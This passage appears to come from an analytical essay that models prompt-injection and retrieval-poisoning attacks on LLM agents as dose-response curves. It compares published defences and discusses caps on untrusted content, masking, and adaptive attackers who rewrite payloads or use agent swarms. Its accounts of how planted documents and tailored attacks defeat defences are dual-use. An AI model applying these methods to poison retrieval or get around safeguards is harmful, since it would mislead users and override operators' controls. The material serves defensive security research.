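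For an agent, the payloads correspond to the agonist and the defence to the antagonist. Suppose that attack success follows a Hill curve with h = 2, an ED50 of five payloads and a ceiling of 80%. One defence multiplies the ED50 by four, and another lowers the ceiling to 20%:

| Payloads | No defence | Curve shifted fourfold | Ceiling lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| 20 | 75% | 40% | 19% |
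| 80 | 80% | 75% | 20% |

An attacker can cancel the shift by planting four times as many pages. Researchers who tested no more than five payloads would miss this and recommend the shift, because it looks like the better defence at that dose. The shift protects more when payloads are hard to plant. Forum comments are easy to post, while each planted file on a company's server might require a stolen password. The shift also protects more if something else limits the dose. If the agent never reads more than five untrusted pages, the shifted curve stops at 5%.

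*Identification of Glycyrrhiza as the rikkunshito constituent with the highest antagonistic potential* uses a quick check that needs only two doses. A competitive antagonist blocks a smaller percentage of the response when the agonist dose is high, while a non-competitive one blocks about the same percentage at both doses. The same check works on the results of Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *ShieldRAG*. They planted one to five documents per question in a system that reads five, running on Llama-3.1-8B, and compared several defences:

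| Defence | Accuracy, nothing planted | Attack success, 1 planted | 3 planted | 5 planted | Successes prevented at 1 | Successes prevented at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 33% | 64% | 88% | | |
| RobustRAG | 43% | 22% | 43% | 84% | 33% | 5% |
| Astute RAG | 63% | 11% | 14% | 44% | 67% | 50% |
| TrustRAG | 57% | 12% | 15% | 21% | 64% | 76% |
| ShieldRAG | 63% | 9% | 10% | 14% | 73% | 84% |

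RobustRAG answers from each document separately and then combines the answers, so it fails once most of the documents are planted. It also lowers accuracy by 12 points when there is no attack. TrustRAG and ShieldRAG, which Wei and colleagues developed, keep attack success low even when planted documents can fill all five slots. Both rely partly on what the model learned in training. Llama answered 56% of these public questions correctly without any documents, but its training would not have covered a company's internal prices, so attack success might not stay low with private files. Each figure comes from 100 questions, and the gap between TrustRAG and ShieldRAG could be due to chance.

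A defence can also make the curve steeper. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that keeps at most five of ten retrieved documents, choosing those that agree best with the majority. With one or two planted documents, attack success stayed below 14%. With four or more, the attacker's answer became more common than the right one. The filter created a practical threshold, so it protects against an attacker who can plant two documents but does little against one who can plant five. When there was no attack, the filter reduced accuracy from 86% to 72% in one test and did not reduce it in another.

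Comparisons between curves need to include the floor, which is how often the attacker's answers appear when nothing is planted. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) shows that a defence can block some of these answers while introducing others, so the study also measures the floor.

The length of each run can affect the diagnosis too. In *Pharmacological Profile of Nociceptin/Orphanin FQ Receptors Interacting with G-Proteins and β-Arrestins 2*, two antagonists strongly lowered the maximum response five minutes after the agonist was added, but at 15 minutes they only shifted the curve. Similarly, stopping every agent run after a few steps could make a delay look like a lower maximum.

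### Capping untrusted content

A developer can't cap payloads directly, because nobody knows in advance which documents are payloads. The cap has to cover all untrusted documents, and in the worst case the attacker fills every place. Halving such a cap from ten to five has very different effects on different curves:

| Curve | Cap of 10 | Cap of 5 | Loss at which the lower cap pays |
|---|---|---|---|
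| Independent, p = 0.05 | 40% | 23% | 57 tasks |
| Hill, ED50 10, h = 4 | 50% | 6% | 23 tasks |
| Hill, ED50 0.5, h = 1 | 95% | 91% | 231 tasks |

The last column weighs the cap against its cost. Let a be the share of runs that an attacker targets, ΔP the fall in attack success, L the loss from one successful attack, and c the share of ordinary tasks that the agent fails because it reads less. If L is measured in units of the value of one completed task, the lower cap is worth having when:

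a × ΔP × L > c

The table assumes that attackers target one run in 1,000 and that the lower cap spoils one ordinary task in 100. On the steep curve, the cap is worth using if a successful attack does at least as much damage as 23 failed tasks. On the saturated curve, an attack has to do ten times that much damage. *PRA-RAG* (2026) handles a similar trade-off by minimising attack success while requiring a minimum accuracy, which rules out the trivial solutions of reading nothing or refusing everything.

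A lower cap can help the attacker. If three planted documents rank at the top of a list of ten, cutting the list to five raises their share from 30% to 60%. Quan and colleagues varied the size of the retrieved set while keeping one planted document in it. When the set grew from eight to 16 documents, attack success fell from 5% to 1% on one dataset and from 8% to 5% on another, though a third showed no steady trend. The differences are small, and the filter was running throughout, but they suggest that a cap is a poor defence when success depends on the planted documents' share of the retrieved set.

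Reading less also reduces accuracy. In *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), the model needed at least five retrieved texts to answer reliably after filtering. *RAGuard* (2026) removes only one influential passage whenever a detector flags a query. This stopped every measured attack, but at a poisoning ratio of 30%, recall (the share of relevant passages found) fell from 31.8% to 27.4%.

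The strictest limits researchers have tested restrict where untrusted text can go and don't cap the number of documents. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a design where the model that uses tools never reads untrusted text, and a second model without tools reads it. Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to web pages in *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*. Their software replaces reviews, comments and similar material with labelled placeholders. If the agent needs information from the hidden text, an isolated model reads it and can return only a number, a date, a yes or no, or a choice from a list.

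This sets the acting model's internal dose of free text to zero. Across 100 tasks on ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many as before, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. None of the attacks in a separate security test succeeded. On GitLab, a real site for sharing code, agents couldn't complete tasks that needed a passage of someone else's text unless the user approved it first. Nikolić and colleagues also point out that Google Chrome's agent already hides embedded frames that come from sites unrelated to the user's task.

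Other systems restrict what the agent can do, or which messages it accepts. In *IterInject*, Chen and colleagues found that isolating tool calls from untrusted content cut attack success on a DeepSeek model from 32.9% to 0.4%. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) simulated a gate that replaces unsigned messages with a notice, and this eliminated one class of attack on all 37 models tested. But *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that defences enforcing strict limits on actions often cost up to three times as much to run, or refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

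### Untested doses and other models

Toxicologists usually test animals at much higher doses than people encounter. For a chemical without an assumed threshold, they may draw a straight line down from the benchmark dose to a dose whose risk society accepts. Going from a 10% risk to a one-in-a-million risk this way divides the dose by 100,000. For other chemicals, they commonly divide the starting dose by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others.

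These safety factors work poorly for payloads. The hotel agent's benchmark dose was 3.3 payloads, and a hundredth of that is one payload in every 30 runs. The only cap on documents per run that guarantees a dose that low is zero. The protection a given factor provides also depends on the curve. At low doses, cutting the dose tenfold reduces the risk tenfold if h = 1 and 10,000-fold if h = 4. It makes more sense for a developer to apply the safety margin to the acceptable success rate and then see what cap, if any, achieves it.

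Researchers who study agents have less need to extrapolate downwards than toxicologists do, because the smallest count is one payload and they can test that directly. Extrapolating upwards is harder, and they need to do it when an attacker plants more payloads than any experiment did. A Hill curve with h = 1, an ED50 of nine payloads and a ceiling of 100% gives success rates of 10%, 25% and 36% at one, three and five payloads. A curve with the same h, an ED50 of 5.5 and a ceiling of 70% gives 11%, 25% and 33%. No ordinary experiment at those doses could distinguish the two curves, but at 100 payloads the first predicts 92% and the second 66%.

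Extrapolating from one model to another is riskier still. The tenfold factor for species is based on long experience with how much animals and people differ, and models differ by more. In the coding tests described earlier, a single payload succeeded 0.6% of the time against GPT-5.6 and 67% against Gemini 3.1 Pro. If payloads acted independently, GPT-5.6 would have to read about 180 payloads to be as likely to fail as Gemini 3.1 Pro is after reading one.

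Testing on a cheaper model in place of the target can also create false confidence. Hofer and colleagues found that payloads optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5, even though an automated attacker working directly on GPT-5 sometimes succeeded. A payload's potency depends on the model that receives it, so no fixed factor converts one model's curve into another's.

### Attackers who adapt

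The most serious objection to using these curves for security is that an attacker can rewrite a payload overnight, whereas a milligram of arsenic is equally toxic from year to year. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked 12 published defences with methods tailored to each. Most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero, but the tailored attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence marks untrusted text with special symbols, and another repeats the user's request after it. Fixed attacks succeeded against these two as little as 1% of the time, and tailored ones more than 95%. A dose-response study with the fixed payloads could have produced a flat, reassuring curve that was almost worthless for predicting how well tailored attacks would work.

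The best reply is to fit the curve to adaptive attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) recommends making them a standard part of testing. One of the defences it examined let through a meaningful number of attacks only when the attacker could revise each payload over ten rounds. Dhouib and colleagues achieved 1.0% attack success with their training method, but by this standard the result is provisional, because they used attacks written independently of the defended model. An adaptive study must give the attacker the same search budget at every dose. Otherwise, a rise in the curve could come from extra effort instead of extra content.

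A researcher can also treat payload quality as a second dose axis, much as toxicologists express a mixture of related chemicals as an equivalent amount of one of them. If rewriting makes each payload three times as potent, five rewritten payloads should have the same effect as 15 originals, and on a logarithmic axis the whole curve should move left without changing shape. If rewriting also raises the curve's maximum, a single potency figure can't describe the change.

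Quality and dose can interact when better-written documents get past a filter more often. Wei and colleagues let an attacker who knew ShieldRAG's filter rewrite five planted documents up to ten times in total. The average number that survived the first filter rose from 1.07 to 2.27 per question, so rewriting roughly doubled the internal dose while the applied dose stayed at five. Attack success rose from 20% to 27%, but this increase is uncertain because the experiment used only 100 questions.

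The second axis has no agreed unit and no known upper limit. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used teams of AI agents to search for payloads in 100 scenarios, each with one place for the attacker's text. Three attackers built on Gemini Flash models never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon within 150 queries. Zero successes in 100 scenarios suggests a success rate of at most 3% for these weaker attackers, but an attacker built on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 with its full budget of 320. Nobody can test a defence against an attacker built on a model that doesn't exist yet.

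### Weak tasks, new models and rare disasters

Unlike a pollutant, which reaches people whether or not they are sensitive to it, an attacker can look for the most vulnerable tasks. Across the four models that Chen and colleagues attacked, optimised payloads succeeded in 54% of banking tasks, 11% of office tasks and 31% of tasks overall. An attacker who wanted money would target the banking tasks, so the overall average would understate the risk. An obvious response is to fit a separate curve for each kind of task and judge the agent by the worst one.

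The tasks with the highest measured attack success rates can look worse than they are because of chance. Suppose 100 tasks all have a true rate of 10% and the researcher runs each ten times. There is a 72% chance that at least one will appear to have a rate of 40% or more. Fresh runs of the worst-looking tasks would correct this, but they can't identify a vulnerable task that the benchmark left out.

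Models also change quickly. With the same attacker and 150 queries, Kurakin and colleagues broke 97 of 100 scenarios on Gemini 3.6 Flash, 69 on 3.7 Flash, 66 on 3.8 Flash and 13 on Gemini 4 Argon. They had switched off the protective software that normally surrounds these models, so the figures don't describe finished products. A toxicologist's measurements can stay useful for decades, while a developer may have to repeat an agent study with every release. Repeating the study is fairly easy because it runs in software, but if the payloads stay the same, developers may train against them and improve the curve without making the agent much safer. If the payloads change, the new curve can't be compared with the old one.

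The last objection is that a success rate ignores severity, counting the theft of $10 and the theft of $1 million equally. A researcher could plot the average loss per run instead, but rare, very large losses make that average very hard to estimate. If one successful attack in 100 costs $1 million and the others cost $10, the average loss per success is about $10,000. A study that recorded 50 successes would have a 60% chance of seeing no large loss at all, in which case its estimate of that average would be $10.

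If even one successful attack would be intolerable, a developer needs a barrier that doesn't depend on the model's judgement. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine configurations against an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked secrets, while a filter written in ordinary code to check each response leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves a guarantee for agents that permanently lose access to vulnerable tools the first time they read untrusted text. The proof assumes, among other things, that each injection asks for a single tool call. The number of payloads doesn't matter for actions that such a rule blocks.

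False beliefs are harder to block this way, because the agent often has to use information from untrusted sources. Nikolić and colleagues' masking keeps the agent from following instructions in a hotel review, but the isolated model can still return a wrong rating. Since it reads each review separately, one payload can corrupt only one rating. With 200 reviews on a scale of one to five stars, changing one rating moves the average by at most 0.02 stars, so an attacker must corrupt at least 25 ratings to move it by half a star. In this case the attacker needs volume, and a dose-response curve can show how much.
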